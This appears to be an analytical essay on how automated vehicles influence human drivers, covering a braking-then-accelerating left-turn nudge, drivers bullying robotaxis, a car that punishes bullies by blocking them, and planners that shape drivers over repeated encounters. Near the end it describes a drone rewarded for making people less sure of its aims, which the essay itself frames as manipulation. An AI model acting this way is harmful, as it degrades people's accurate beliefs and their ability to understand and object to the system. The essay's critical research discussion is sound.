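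The car held its speed for a quarter of a second and then followed one of five speed profiles for two seconds. Each driver met every combination of gap and profile 20 times, for a total of 3,800 left turns. The researchers also included cars that were obviously too close or obviously far enough away, so that drivers had to look before deciding whether to turn.

| Profile | First second | Next second | Coefficient | Odds of turning, relative to constant speed |
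|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long acceleration | +4 m/s² | +4 m/s² | −0.78 | 0.46 |
| Brief acceleration | +4 m/s² | −4 m/s² | −0.13 | 0.88 (not detectably different from 1) |
| Constant speed | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Brief slowing | −4 m/s² | +4 m/s² | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Long braking | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² | 1.50 | 4.5 |

The coefficients come from a logistic regression, which adds the effects of the gap and the profile on the logarithm of the odds of turning. The fitted equation predicts that a typical driver facing the 4.5-second gap would turn about 25% of the time if the car kept its speed and 35% of the time if it slowed briefly. For the 5.5-second gap, the figures are 67% and 77%. At either gap, the brief slowing would therefore lead to about ten more turns per hundred encounters.

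On average, the brief slowing made drivers more willing to turn by about as much as the real delay justified. In the regression, one extra second of initial gap had a coefficient of 1.82, so the slowing had the same effect as 0.27 seconds of additional gap (0.50/1.82), though anything from about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds would fit the data. A car that slows by 4 metres per second and recovers ends up 4 metres behind where it would have been, so it arrives 0.22 or 0.28 seconds late, depending on its speed.

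Brief acceleration had no detectable effect, although it brings the car to the junction about a quarter of a second early. This may be partly because time-to-arrival is distance divided by speed, so slowing by 4 metres per second changes it more than speeding up by 4 does. With the shorter gap, the slowing car's time-to-arrival is 1.1 seconds longer at the turning point of the manoeuvre than it would have been at constant speed, while the accelerating car's is only 0.7 seconds shorter.

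Drivers could also press a button whenever the car's behaviour seemed "confusing, weird, or unintuitive". Long braking drew by far the most presses, with about 30 times the odds at constant speed. Brief slowing roughly doubled the odds (*p* = 0.03). After long braking, the car continued at its reduced speed and reached the junction after about 7 or 11 seconds instead of 4.5 or 5.5. Most of the presses came from drivers who had decided not to turn, probably because they had to wait longer for the car to pass. Long braking also made drivers who did turn take about a quarter of a second longer to decide, whereas brief slowing had no detectable effect on timing.

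### Evidence that builds up to a boundary

To explain these choices, Zgonnikov and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have applied to quick two-way decisions since the 1970s. The model assumes that a person judging the gap gathers evidence over time, some of it mistaken, and decides when the total is large enough.

In the model, *x* is the running total of evidence. It changes at the rate

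d*x*/d*t* = *s*(*t*) + noise

and the driver turns if *x* reaches an upper boundary, +*B*, or waits if it reaches a lower one, −*B*. The term *s*(*t*) is the drift, the strength and direction of the evidence at that moment. It depends on the car's time-to-arrival, TTA, and its distance in metres, *d*:

*s*(*t*) = α(TTA(*t*) + β*d*(*t*) − θ)

θ is the critical gap. If time-to-arrival plus weighted distance is above θ, the evidence favours turning, and if it is below θ, the evidence favours waiting. The values that fitted best were α = 0.55, β = 0.005, θ = 6.8 and *B* = 1.3. The model adds a further 0.19 seconds on average for processes outside the decision, such as moving a foot.

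The total starts 67% of the way from zero to the boundary for turning, so a driver needs only 0.43 more units of evidence to turn, but 2.17 units in the other direction to wait. Zgonnikov and colleagues suggest that this is because participants were told to turn left every time and only had to choose when. The starting point explains why people who turned decided about a second sooner than people who waited.

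At 80 metres the distance term adds only 0.4, so the drift favours turning only if the time-to-arrival is above 6.4 seconds. Both gaps in the experiment were shorter than this. When the car kept its speed, then, from the start the evidence favoured waiting. In the model, drivers who still turned did so because of the head start and the noise.

For the 4.5-second gap, the effect of slowing looks like this:

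| Time since the car appeared | Constant speed: TTA | Constant speed: drift | Brief slowing: TTA | Brief slowing: drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 4.24 s | −1.20 | 4.24 s | −1.20 |
| 1.25 s | 3.24 s | −1.80 | 4.33 s | −1.19 |
| 2.25 s | 2.24 s | −2.40 | 2.47 s | −2.26 |

This calculation checks the entry at 1.25 seconds. The slowing car is 59.75 metres away and travelling at 13.8 metres per second, so its time-to-arrival is 4.33 seconds and the drift is 0.55 × (4.33 + 0.30 − 6.8), or −1.19. At constant speed, it would be 57.75 metres away with a time-to-arrival of 3.24 seconds, and the drift would be 0.55 × (3.24 + 0.29 − 6.8), or −1.80.

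Braking at this rate holds the gap constant for a second. The evidence still favours waiting but stops getting stronger, which gives noise more chance to carry an undecided driver over the nearer boundary. By 1.25 seconds, the slowing has added about 0.29 units of evidence in favour of turning, roughly two-thirds of the 0.43 units between the starting point and the decision to turn. People who turned took about 0.6 seconds on average to decide, so many had made their choice before the car slowed much, and the manoeuvre works mainly on those still hesitating.

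Zgonnikov and colleagues compared eight versions of the model using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Adding the head start improved the score from 5050 to 4610. Adding a separate term for the car's acceleration made it slightly worse, at 4620. Drivers seem to have responded to the larger gap and not to the braking itself as a signal. The researchers are cautious about this conclusion because the simulator's picture was coarse and a change of speed is hard to see from 80 metres. They also say that strong braking might work as a conscious signal while weak braking doesn't.

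### Predictions and misses

In a fairly demanding test, the researchers fitted the model only to trials with constant speed, long acceleration and long braking, then used it to predict the two brief manoeuvres. It reproduced the pattern of choices and closely matched 19 of the 20 distributions of response times across the whole experiment.

The exception was drivers who waited when the car slowed briefly. The model predicted that they would take 0.3 to 0.4 seconds longer to decide than their actual average of 1.6 seconds. With the 5.5-second gap, it also predicted a second cluster of decisions to wait at around two seconds, once the car had sped up again, but real drivers showed no such cluster. Many of them apparently decided early to wait, when the evidence for waiting was still weak. The model also understated how much long acceleration deterred drivers from turning at the shorter gap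 and how much long braking encouraged them to turn at the longer one.

Missing data weakens the test somewhat. In 30% of the turns, drivers had already pressed the accelerator before they could see the oncoming car, so the researchers couldn't tell when they had decided. They left these turns out of the modelling, along with the 11% of waiting decisions in which the driver forgot to press the button that marked the choice. The impatient drivers who accelerated early may well be the ones an automated car most needs to predict.

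Once fitted, the model can predict drivers' decisions for any speed profile. Zgonnikov and colleagues simulated a car 90 metres and 6 seconds away that slowed for between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds, at up to 5 m/s², and then sped up again. Longer and harder slowing made drivers more likely to turn and, except at the extremes, slower to decide. The probability of turning peaked at 98%, when the car dropped from 15 to 2.5 m/s. This is below the 100% expected for a car that has practically stopped, because a simulated driver who reaches the boundary for waiting cannot reconsider, whereas a real driver would look again and go.

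Judging by the reviews, these predictions remain untested. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply models of this family to traffic, from a search last run in October 2026. Three are on left turns, and the Delft experiment is the only one of these in which the oncoming car changes speed. The review would not include a replication that counted turns without fitting such a model, but the evidence for the effect appears to come from one group of 19 young people in one simulator.

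Bontje and colleagues also give reasons for caution about the model. Fourteen of the 28 publications, including the Delft one, estimated a single set of values for all participants together, and those values may not describe any individual. Studies disagree about whether the boundaries move closer together as time runs out. The model needed moving boundaries to explain response times in an earlier left-turn study but not in the slowing experiment. In 2025, researchers applied a related model, without refitting it, to pedestrians facing a car that yields. It matched the data in fewer conditions than a simpler model with a perceptual threshold. Bontje and colleagues have little reason to exaggerate these problems, since 23 of the 28 publications share an author with their review.

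### No effect on overtaking

The closest thing to a second test is *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024), in which 30 drivers followed a slow vehicle on a simulated two-lane rural road and decided whether to overtake it. When a driver pulled out to look, an oncoming car appeared 240 or 280 metres away, with a time-to-arrival of 6 or 10 seconds. It either kept its speed or braked for two seconds at 2.5 or 5 m/s² and then took two seconds to recover.

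The researchers expected the slowing to encourage overtaking, but found no evidence that it did. Across 3,438 decisions, the coefficients for weak and strong slowing were 0.06 and 0.07, each with a standard error of 0.10. Strong slowing could plausibly have multiplied the odds of overtaking by up to about 1.3, so an effect as large as the 1.65 in the left-turn study is unlikely. Response times didn't change detectably either.

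Even in the slowest condition, where a car travelling at about 40 km/h would have almost stopped by the end of the strong braking, drivers behaved as if it had not slowed, so the result can't be explained by the slowing being too gentle. Mohammad and colleagues think that people may be unable to see such changes from 240 metres, or that the simulator's screen was too coarse to show them. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. If people can't see the changes at that distance, the manoeuvre would also fail on real roads, but if the screen was the problem, it might work there.

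The fitted models also suggest that the left-turning drivers relied less on distance than the overtaking drivers did. Mohammad and colleagues used the same drift formula for overtaking, but their weight on distance was 0.52, compared with 0.005 for the left-turning drivers. One second of time-to-arrival therefore counted as much as 200 metres of distance for the left-turning drivers, but only about 2 metres for the overtaking drivers. Brief braking changes a car's time-to-arrival a lot and its position only a little, so it should influence people who judge by time and have little effect on people who judge by distance. The parameters in these models can trade off against one another, which makes the exact ratio unreliable, but a hundredfold difference is hard to explain that way alone.

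In half of the trials, participants believed that the experimenter was driving the oncoming car from another simulator, though the same script controlled it in every trial. Drivers overtook about as often in both cases (*p* = 0.96 for the difference), which is some evidence against the worry that people treat a car differently once they know it is automated. Mohammad and colleagues point out that drivers in two earlier studies did accept smaller gaps in front of automated cars, but they had been told beforehand how the cars would behave. If that explains why the results differ, the effect could appear on real roads as people learn how automated cars behave.

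### Yielding and then taking it back

Zgonnikov and colleagues do not recommend that automated cars use this manoeuvre. They describe it as ambiguous by design, "a brief yielding signal quickly succeeded by the signal of asserting priority", and add that some participants disliked it and that passengers might too. Braking at 4 m/s² is about 0.4 g, which a passenger would notice.

The manoeuvre counts as a nudge because a driver can ignore it and wait, which loses about a quarter of a second. But Thaler and Sunstein's conditions concern the burden of refusing a nudge, and here the danger is in following it, because the driver who turns crosses the path of a car that is about to speed up.

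The slowing gives that driver some extra time, but much less than the driver would expect from the car's lowest speed. With the 4.5-second gap, a driver who looks at the car 1.25 seconds after it appears, and assumes it will hold its current speed, would expect it to arrive in 4.33 seconds, but it arrives in 3.47. With the 5.5-second gap, the same driver would expect it in 6.1 seconds, but it arrives in 4.5.

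A defender of the manoeuvre can answer that it didn't mislead drivers. Their willingness to turn rose by about as much as the real delay warranted, and most of those who turned had decided before the car reached its lowest speed. Human drivers also slow a little when someone ahead looks likely to turn, and speed up again if that person stays put. This defence is fair for the average driver, but it is weaker for a driver who was still hesitating at 1.25 seconds, who is the person the manoeuvre is meant to influence. The experiment recorded choices, timing and complaints, but the published results don't include how closely the cars passed each other, so we can't tell whether such drivers had less room than they expected.

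The complaints also don't help much in judging honesty. Long braking drew the most complaints because drivers noticed it wasting their time, but it was the more truthful signal. The car kept to its lower speed, so drivers who turned had more time than they could have expected. Brief slowing suggested that drivers would have extra time, but they lost most of it when the car sped up again. Few people objected, because they mostly didn't notice or didn't mind that the car's apparent intention had changed.

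Research on narrow passages, where parked cars leave room for only one vehicle, gives a better idea of what a clear signal looks like. Priority isn't settled there, so drivers have to work it out from each other's movements. Strelau, Imbsweiler and colleagues observed drivers in such places and sorted their movements into offensive and defensive ones (*Cooperation Behavior of Drivers at Inner City Deadlock-Situations*). *An AV-MV negotiation method based on synchronous prompt information* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier studies, which found that people read slowing as giving way, and steady speed or acceleration as insisting on going first. By that reading, the Delft car signals for one second that it is giving way and in the next that it is going first. The paper also cites evidence that people feel in more danger, and trust an automated car less, when its movements are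 hard to understand.

Two simulator studies of narrow passages suggest that a change of speed alone is a weak signal. In *Communication via motion* (2021), from the Technical University of Munich, 34 drivers met an automated car that held its speed or slowed in one or two steps, with or without a shift to one side. When the car also shifted sideways, drivers got through faster, had fewer crashes and rated its communication more highly. In *Do Drivers have Preconceived Ideas about an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behaviour?*, by Li, Lee and colleagues, 40 drivers met a car that slowed from 30 metres before the passage and stopped 10 metres short of it. Drivers felt safer, understood the car better and trusted it more when it moved aside as it slowed. Telling drivers that a human was driving the car did not change any of these ratings.

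In both studies, the clearest car gave two cues that agreed, whereas the Delft car gave contradictory cues by slowing and then speeding up. The comparison isn't exact, because an oncoming car at a junction already has right of way, so a driver who knows the rules has less reason to read a slight slowing as an offer. But a driver who does take it as an offer and turns has no legal priority when the car speeds up.

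As tested, the manoeuvre is a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, which doesn't require honesty, but it is still somewhat misleading because the car was scripted to speed up again whether or not the driver had started to turn. A real car could watch the driver, keep its lower speed if they begin to move, and speed up again only if they stay where they are. Slowing would then be a real offer to let the driver go first. It would delay the passengers by more than a quarter of a second whenever a driver accepted, so a manufacturer might prefer the scripted version.

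## A car that punishes drivers who force it to give way

The car in the Delft experiment briefly seemed to offer drivers time to turn, but a driver who is sure that an automated car will stop can go first without an offer, even when the car has right of way. Researchers call this bullying. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Cooper, Lee and colleagues programmed a simulated car to punish drivers who do this. Whether real cars need anything similar depends on how often people exploit cautious ones.

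### Do people take advantage of cautious cars?

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to predict that pedestrians would force automated cars to give way. He modelled a pedestrian and a driver playing chicken at a crosswalk. The pedestrian lets a human driver go first but walks out in front of an automated car. Millard-Ball explains in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* that the pedestrian knows the automated car won't be drunk or distracted and will obey the law. Automated cars could therefore be slow in busy cities. This prediction depends on people being able to tell which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that this would be difficult while such cars were rare. People in cities with robotaxis now recognise them on sight.

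Survey answers mostly support the prediction. In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) asked 998 drivers in China and South Korea how likely they were to do eleven aggressive things, such as overtaking a slow car on the wrong side. Drivers who read that the other car was automated said they were more likely to bully it than those who read that a human was driving. Dislike of the technology explains little of this, since people's attitude to automated cars barely correlated with their intention to bully them (*r* = −0.087).

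A weaker sense of wrongdoing may explain more. In *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, Liu, Zhai and Li (2022) showed 956 people a video of a car braking repeatedly in front of another. Viewers found this more acceptable and less immoral when the car behind was automated, but only if the questions reminded them of this. But in another survey, reported in *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Liu, 2022), people intended to be as polite to automated cars as to human drivers.

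These surveys record intentions, but *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined behaviour, using recordings published by the robotaxi company Waymo. It compared 706 occasions when a human driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 when one cut in front of a human-driven vehicle nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven vehicles, and most of the difference remained when the speeds were similar.

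Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that will give way, or they may have judged correctly that it brakes reliably and that a smaller gap is safe. Other details also make exploitation less certain. Gaps under 5 metres, the most aggressive kind, were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%). In 91% of the cut-ins in front of it, the Waymo wasn't gaining on the other vehicle as it entered the lane, so many of these drivers may have overtaken a slower car and moved back in.

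Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, found little conflict in 7,636 lane changes from the same collection of recordings. They looked for social dilemmas, in which cooperating makes traffic safer but leaves a driver open to exploitation. Only about 4% of lane changes created a social dilemma for the vehicle changing lanes and 11% for the vehicle behind it, and few of these resembled the game of chicken. Automated cars cooperated more often than human drivers in both positions. Chung and colleagues warn that the recordings contain inaccuracies and that their study is mainly about method. These inaccuracies could also affect a two-metre difference in gaps.

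Some people knowingly exploit the cars. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a driver says she goes first at stop signs when she doesn't have right of way, because the Waymo will stop. Riders interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that other vehicles cut off their overcautious cars. We can't tell from these accounts how common the behaviour is.

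If drivers often exploit automated cars' yielding, they slow other road users too. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models an "exploitation window", a range of gaps in which a driver would cut in front of an automated car but not a human-driven one. In the model, the automated cars' braking causes traffic jams. The road carries the least traffic when about 45% of vehicles are automated, because exploitation requires both a human driver to cut in and an automated car to yield. However, the model assumes that drivers are certain automated cars will yield and expect human drivers not to, so it shows how exploitation would affect traffic but isn't evidence that it happens.

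Waymo has responded by making its cars "confidently assertive", as Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Cooper and colleagues instead kept the car polite and added a penalty for drivers who took advantage of this.

### A threat with a limit

If a driver who forces a cautious car to give way will meet it again, the car can make them lose more next time than they gained this time. In game theory, the general result is called the folk theorem. The threat of later punishment in a repeated game can keep both players cooperating if they care enough about later rounds.

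Suppose bullying gains the driver *g* now and the punishment would cost them *L* at the next meeting, which happens with probability *m*. Bullying doesn't pay if

*m* × *L* > *g*

A car could make *L* enormous by ramming the driver or by blocking the road indefinitely. This would be dangerous or absurd, and it would also hurt the car's own passengers. Cooper and colleagues therefore looked for a policy that holds the driver's payoff down to a chosen cap and, within that limit, does as well as possible for the car. They called it a Stackelberg punishment. In the notation used for the Berkeley planner, with *A* for the car's total reward, *B* for the driver's and BR for the driver's best response, it is:

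punishing policy = the *c* that maximises *A*(*c*, BR(*c*)), subject to *B*(*c*, BR(*c*)) ≤ cap

Here *c* is a policy for the whole encounter, including the car's reply to each of the driver's moves. To find the best policy, the researchers represented the encounter as a tree of alternating moves and used an algorithm that works backwards from the ends. At each position, the algorithm records the pairs of payoffs that the car could still bring about, including those it could reach by choosing at random between two moves. At the start of the tree, the algorithm picks the pair that is best for the car among those that give the driver no more than the cap.

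Without the cap, the formula is the ordinary leader-follower solution. In the game that Cooper and colleagues tested, a car following that solution would force everyone else to give way, whether or not it had right of way. The formula doesn't include right of way, so the researchers had to program the car separately to respect it.

### Eighteen seconds on a one-lane bridge

Participants played the game online, looking down on a bridge wide enough for one car. They steered one car with the arrow keys, and software controlled another coming from the opposite side. In every round, one car started noticeably closer to the bridge and had right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds and started closer in half of them. A round paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds the participant took to get across.

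For the 18 people in the control group, the automated car was always cautious. It waited if the participant started closer to the bridge. If the car started closer, it tried to cross, but backed off the bridge when the participant drove onto it. Cooper and colleagues counted a round as bullying if the participant forced the car back and finished first when the car had right of way, or blocked the car until the 26-second limit.

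The 37 people in the experimental group met the same cautious car until they bullied it, at which point it honked. In the next round, the car honked throughout, drove onto the bridge first and stayed there for 18 seconds, blocking the participant and limiting their pay to 2 cents. It became cautious again if the participant respected right of way in that round, but punished them again if they bullied it.

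In the simplified version of the game that the researchers used to compute the policy, a driver earned about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by waiting for a car that crossed at normal speed. Bullying therefore earned the driver about 2 cents more, while the punishment cost 8 or 10, depending on who would otherwise have gone first. The threat should therefore work if the driver thinks the chance of meeting the car again is more than about one in four. In the experiment, participants were certain to meet the car again after every round except the last, when they could bully it without being punished later.

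The punishment also broke the rule it was meant to protect, because a punishing car took the bridge first even when the participant had started closer. It delayed the car's own imaginary passengers too, who sat on the bridge for the same 18 seconds.

### Most bullies stopped, but not all at once

About 15% of people in each group never bullied the car. Cooper and colleagues left them out of the main comparison because they never triggered the punishment. All 16 remaining people in the control group bullied the car more than once. Of the 31 in the experimental group, 14 stopped after doing it once and 17 did it again (*p* = 0.0016). Most of those 17 stopped after a few more rounds.

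So slightly more than half of the bullies didn't stop after one punishment. Some may have needed a second round to connect the delay with their behavior, and others may have been testing whether the car would punish them every time. One participant wrote that being able to barge through made them more aggressive at first, until the car's "agonizingly slow" crossing in the next round canceled the gain.

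In the questionnaire, 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the experimental group. People in the control group evidently knew they were taking advantage of the car and did it anyway. The car got similar ratings whether or not it punished people, with 91% of the control group and 85% of the experimental group calling it fair. This is the best evidence in the study that people will put up with punishment from a machine. However, the groups were so small that only a large difference would have shown up, and the ratings may include people who were never punished.

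The experiment can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the horn. Only the experimental group's car is described as honking, so some participants may have stopped bullying the car because they felt told off. Cooper and colleagues say that people didn't understand the car's behavior without the honking, but they think from the survey comments that the delay mattered more. They could test this by adding one group that hears only the horn and another that is only delayed. If the horn alone stopped most bullying, the case for having the car block drivers would be much weaker.

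Participants also risked very little. They could lose at most a few cents per round, couldn't be hurt, and had no passengers, no appointments and no traffic waiting behind them. Real drivers may get angry instead of learning from the punishment. In a survey of 622 people that Liu describes, respondents expected to feel angrier when an automated car did something annoying than when a human driver did it. The driving experiment is also old and used a cartoon of a road. It shows that people can learn from this kind of threat, but not how they would react to it in a car.

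### The case for letting cars enforce right of way

Police see very few of the times one driver pushes ahead of another. Human drivers mostly deal with this themselves, by honking or closing the gap. If automated cars never respond this way, they remove a restraint that protects everyone, including cautious human drivers whom bullies might otherwise learn to leave alone. Automated cars could restore that restraint by imposing a mild, predictable penalty.

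Fairness is another argument for the punishment. The passenger in the automated car has the same right to go first as anyone else, and a driver who cuts in takes that from them. Unlike a car that becomes assertive towards everybody, the bridge car stays polite to considerate drivers. Its cap also limits how much a punished driver loses.

These are good reasons to discourage bullying, but whether they justify this method depends on who imposes the penalty, whether the right person receives it, and who else is on the road.

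### Authority and mistaken identity

Having right of way doesn't entitle a driver to punish someone who ignored it. If a neighbour takes your parking space, you may complain, but you may not box in their car the next day. A company that programmed its cars to punish drivers this way would define the offence, judge each case, set the penalty and benefit from the result, and the punished drivers would have nobody to appeal to.

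The company would also hold the evidence. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a San Francisco passenger who asked Waymo for video of an attack on the car he was riding in. Waymo refused, saying he had given no proper legal justification. A driver who wanted video to dispute a punishment might well be refused too.

Defenders could reply that the car would be enforcing a public rule, and that an 18-second delay is much less severe than a prison sentence. This somewhat weakens a comparison with courts. But the bridge car enforces the rule by breaking it, so a driver who has right of way in the punishing round suffers the same violation that the car is punishing.

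Mistakes are a more practical problem. On the bridge, the software had exact information about who had right of way and faced the same participant every time. A real car could misjudge who had right of way or confuse one driver with another. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person was directing traffic. A car that misreads a police officer's signal could mistake a driver the officer had waved through for a bully.

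Even a low error rate would matter because bullying is probably uncommon. Suppose that one encounter in 50 involves bullying, and that the software catches 95% of these cases but wrongly flags 2% of ordinary encounters. In 10,000 encounters, it would correctly flag 190 drivers and wrongly flag 196, so more than half of the punishments would fall on drivers who had not bullied the car.

The car also has to recognise the bully later, and in a city the two may never meet again. If the chance of another meeting is 1%, deterring a driver who gains 2 cents by bullying requires a penalty of more than 200 cents. At the experiment's rate of a cent every two seconds, that means blocking the driver for nearly seven minutes. Alternatively, a company's whole fleet could share a list of offenders, so that any of its cars could punish a driver who bullied one of them. This would raise the chance of a second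 meeting, but a number plate identifies only the vehicle, so the fleet may punish someone else who drives it, such as the bully's daughter.

### The people behind and the people inside

The bridge had two cars on it and no traffic behind them. On a real street, a car that blocks one driver usually blocks others too. Waymos that stopped for other reasons show how much disruption this can cause. Motor1 reported that two stationary Waymos held up a driver for 50 minutes in May 2026. Barmann quotes a letter in which San Francisco's mayor wrote that immobilised automated vehicles had blocked key streets after the July 4th fireworks, "ultimately bringing traffic to a standstill". *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on when stopping isn't the safe choice, cites a March 2026 news report about a Waymo that blocked an emergency crew responding to a mass shooting in Austin.

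An 18-second block is much shorter, and designers could forbid it whenever other traffic was near. With that restriction, it would deter few of the drivers it was meant for, because drivers gain most from bullying the car on crowded streets, where there is nearly always somebody behind.

Passengers face a different danger. They haven't agreed to help discipline strangers, and they can't drive away if a stranger retaliates. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash report in which an SUV cut off a Waymo and then backed into it twice, apparently on purpose. The passenger in Barmann's article spent about ten minutes trapped in an immobilised Waymo while two people smashed its windshield. These attacks show what passengers could be exposed to if punishing drivers caused more attacks, but neither followed a punishment, so they can't show that it would.

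### Holding a gap instead of settling a score

A car can discourage bullying without punishing anyone afterwards. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that defends the space in front of the car while another driver is still deciding whether to enter it. When a driver in the next lane hesitates, the car speeds up slightly, within its safety limits, so that the gap looks too small to enter. The driver loses only a place they weren't entitled to. The car doesn't need to recognise the driver later, and it doesn't make anyone else wait.

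The system still has to estimate each driver's style, because closing a gap on someone determined to take it could cause a crash. It bases the estimate on the driver's recent movements, using data collected in the cloud, and lets aggressive drivers in to avoid enraging them. This is sensible for safety, but it gives aggressive drivers an advantage over hesitant ones. A driver who learned how the system worked would have a reason to act more aggressively. Hu and colleagues tested it only in simulation, where drivers can't learn to do this unless someone programs them to.

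Liu, Zhai and Li suggest that automated cars might instead need to look and behave like ordinary ones. Drivers would then be unsure whether a car would yield, so they would show the same restraint as before without any penalty. But people would no longer know when software was responding to them, which would make it harder for them to understand or object to what it does.

The easiest of these methods to defend is for the car to hold a gap it already has the right to and sound its horn when someone takes it. This affects the driver responsible, at the time, and they can see why it is happening. Blocking them in a later encounter requires the car to remember them and be right about what they did, and it also delays anyone behind them. For serious or repeated cases, a company could give its recordings to the police, who can hear the driver's side before deciding on a penalty. That would be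 slower than a block on a bridge and would deter fewer people, but it is worth losing a few seconds at a junction to leave punishment to someone the driver can respond to.

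## Influence over repeated encounters

The bridge car could deter drivers with a delay because it would meet them again. Repeated encounters also let drivers learn how the car behaves. A planner like Berkeley's treats every merge as the first, so it pulls in front of a commuter on Friday just as it did on Monday. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested how long such influence lasts. Sagheb and colleagues' 2025 paper includes these results and a planner designed to keep its influence for longer.

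### Twelve encounters were enough

Forty-five people online and ten people in a driving simulator met an automated car on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, twelve times in each place. Participants scored points for making progress along the road and lost points for crashing. The car used the leader-follower planner, with this reward at each moment:

car's reward = −(driver's speed) − 10 if the cars collide

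Sagheb and colleagues describe the aim as keeping the driver to a safe speed, but the formula contains no speed limit. It rewards any reduction in speed, even if the driver is already driving very slowly. The planner modeled the driver as wanting to go as fast as possible. In that model, the only goal the car and driver shared was avoiding a collision, which carried a penalty of 100 for the driver, ten times the car's.

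The online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. They learned to ignore the automated car, and passed more often in the last encounter than in the first (*p* < 0.001). The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. The simulator drivers learned to anticipate the car and drive around it, and in all three places they got further along the road in their last encounter than in their first.

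Drivers may also have got better at using the simulator. The researchers had the simulator drivers practise alone until they reached expert scores, which makes this less likely. But no group met a car that wasn't programmed to slow them down, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to other traffic in general.

### Modelling a driver who adapts

The 2025 planner no longer assumes that a driver always reacts the same way. With *x* for the state of the road, *c* for the car's controls and *h* for the driver's, its model adds two hidden quantities, *z* and *ρ*:

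*h*(t) = π(*x*(t), *z*(t))

*z*(t + 1) = *g*(*x*(t), *c*(t), *h*(t), *z*(t), *ρ*(t))

*ρ*(t + 1) = *G*(*x*(t), *c*(t), *h*(t), *ρ*(t))

Here *z* is the driver's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and π turns that strategy into actions. The driver changes strategy according to a rule *ρ*, such as "slow down if the car merges". The function *g* updates the strategy, and *G* updates the rule, for instance when a driver tired of being cut off starts speeding up to close the gap.

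The car can measure *x* but has to infer *z* and *ρ* from what the driver does. It keeps probability estimates for both, much as the Berkeley probing planner did for whether a driver was paying attention. It then looks for the actions with the highest expected reward over the whole series of encounters, including their effects on the driver's later strategy and rule. Engineers call this kind of problem a mixed-observability Markov decision process. Solving it exactly is usually impractical, so the software approximates a solution by sampling possible futures.

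Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier planners use simplified versions of this model. The Berkeley planner has no *ρ* and assumes that the driver makes the best response to whatever the car is about to do. Other planners learn *z* from experience but hold *ρ* constant, so they have to start learning again when people change their rule.

One simulated driver defers to the car until it has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, then turns aggressive and expects the car to give way. Suppose a merge slows this driver only while the driver is deferential, and nobody crashes. Over 30 encounters, a car that merges every time slows the driver only in the first four, while a car that merges every other time never triggers the change and slows the driver 15 times. In simulations of 100 encounters, the new planner held drivers back more than the leader-follower planner did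 and had fewer collisions.

The simulated driver also becomes deferential again after a crash. A planner that learned this could benefit from crashing, and only the collision penalty would offset that benefit. The new planner did not exploit this, but the example shows that software allowed to shape people's habits may find ways of doing so that its designers never considered.

### A reward for keeping people unsure

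For an experiment with a drone, the researchers used a simpler controller that looks only one step ahead. In this version, *ρ* is the person's belief about what the drone is trying to achieve, and the drone earns a bonus when that belief is uncertain:

objective = total task reward + *w* × *H*(person's next belief)

*H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(i) log₂ *b*(i)

*H* is the entropy of the belief, *b*(i) is the probability the person gives to each possible aim, and the designer sets the weight *w*. Suppose a person thinks the drone either cares about avoiding collisions or doesn't. The entropy is 0.47 if they are 90% sure that it does, and 1 if they think the two are equally likely. With *w* = 1, the drone would give up as much as 0.53 units of task reward to move the person from the first belief to the second.

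The Berkeley probing planner was rewarded for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver, while this drone is rewarded for increasing the person's uncertainty about it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where their actions reveal their goals. A robot that combined this method with the drone's entropy term would learn about people while making itself harder to understand.

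The drone's reward included a penalty for collisions, so a person who was sure that it would try to avoid them was right. The entropy term rewarded the drone for making that person less sure. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier paper that such robots may "mislead" people. The drone's behavior fits the sense of manipulation used here for traffic better than an ordinary merge does, because it works by making people's beliefs less accurate. Even a little doubt may be enough to make a person yield, since in the game of chicken, a driver who would suffer badly in a crash goes first only if they are almost certain that the other side will yield.

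Eleven people, ten of them men, walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while the drone flew across their path. They encountered each of the drone's two versions 25 times. The leader-follower drone always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance. The drone with the entropy term switched at random between backing off early and backing off late, and it spent much less time flying backwards (*p* < 0.001). The leader-follower drone reversed for longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight. This difference was not significant (*p* = 0.09), so it is weak evidence that the drone's influence decayed.

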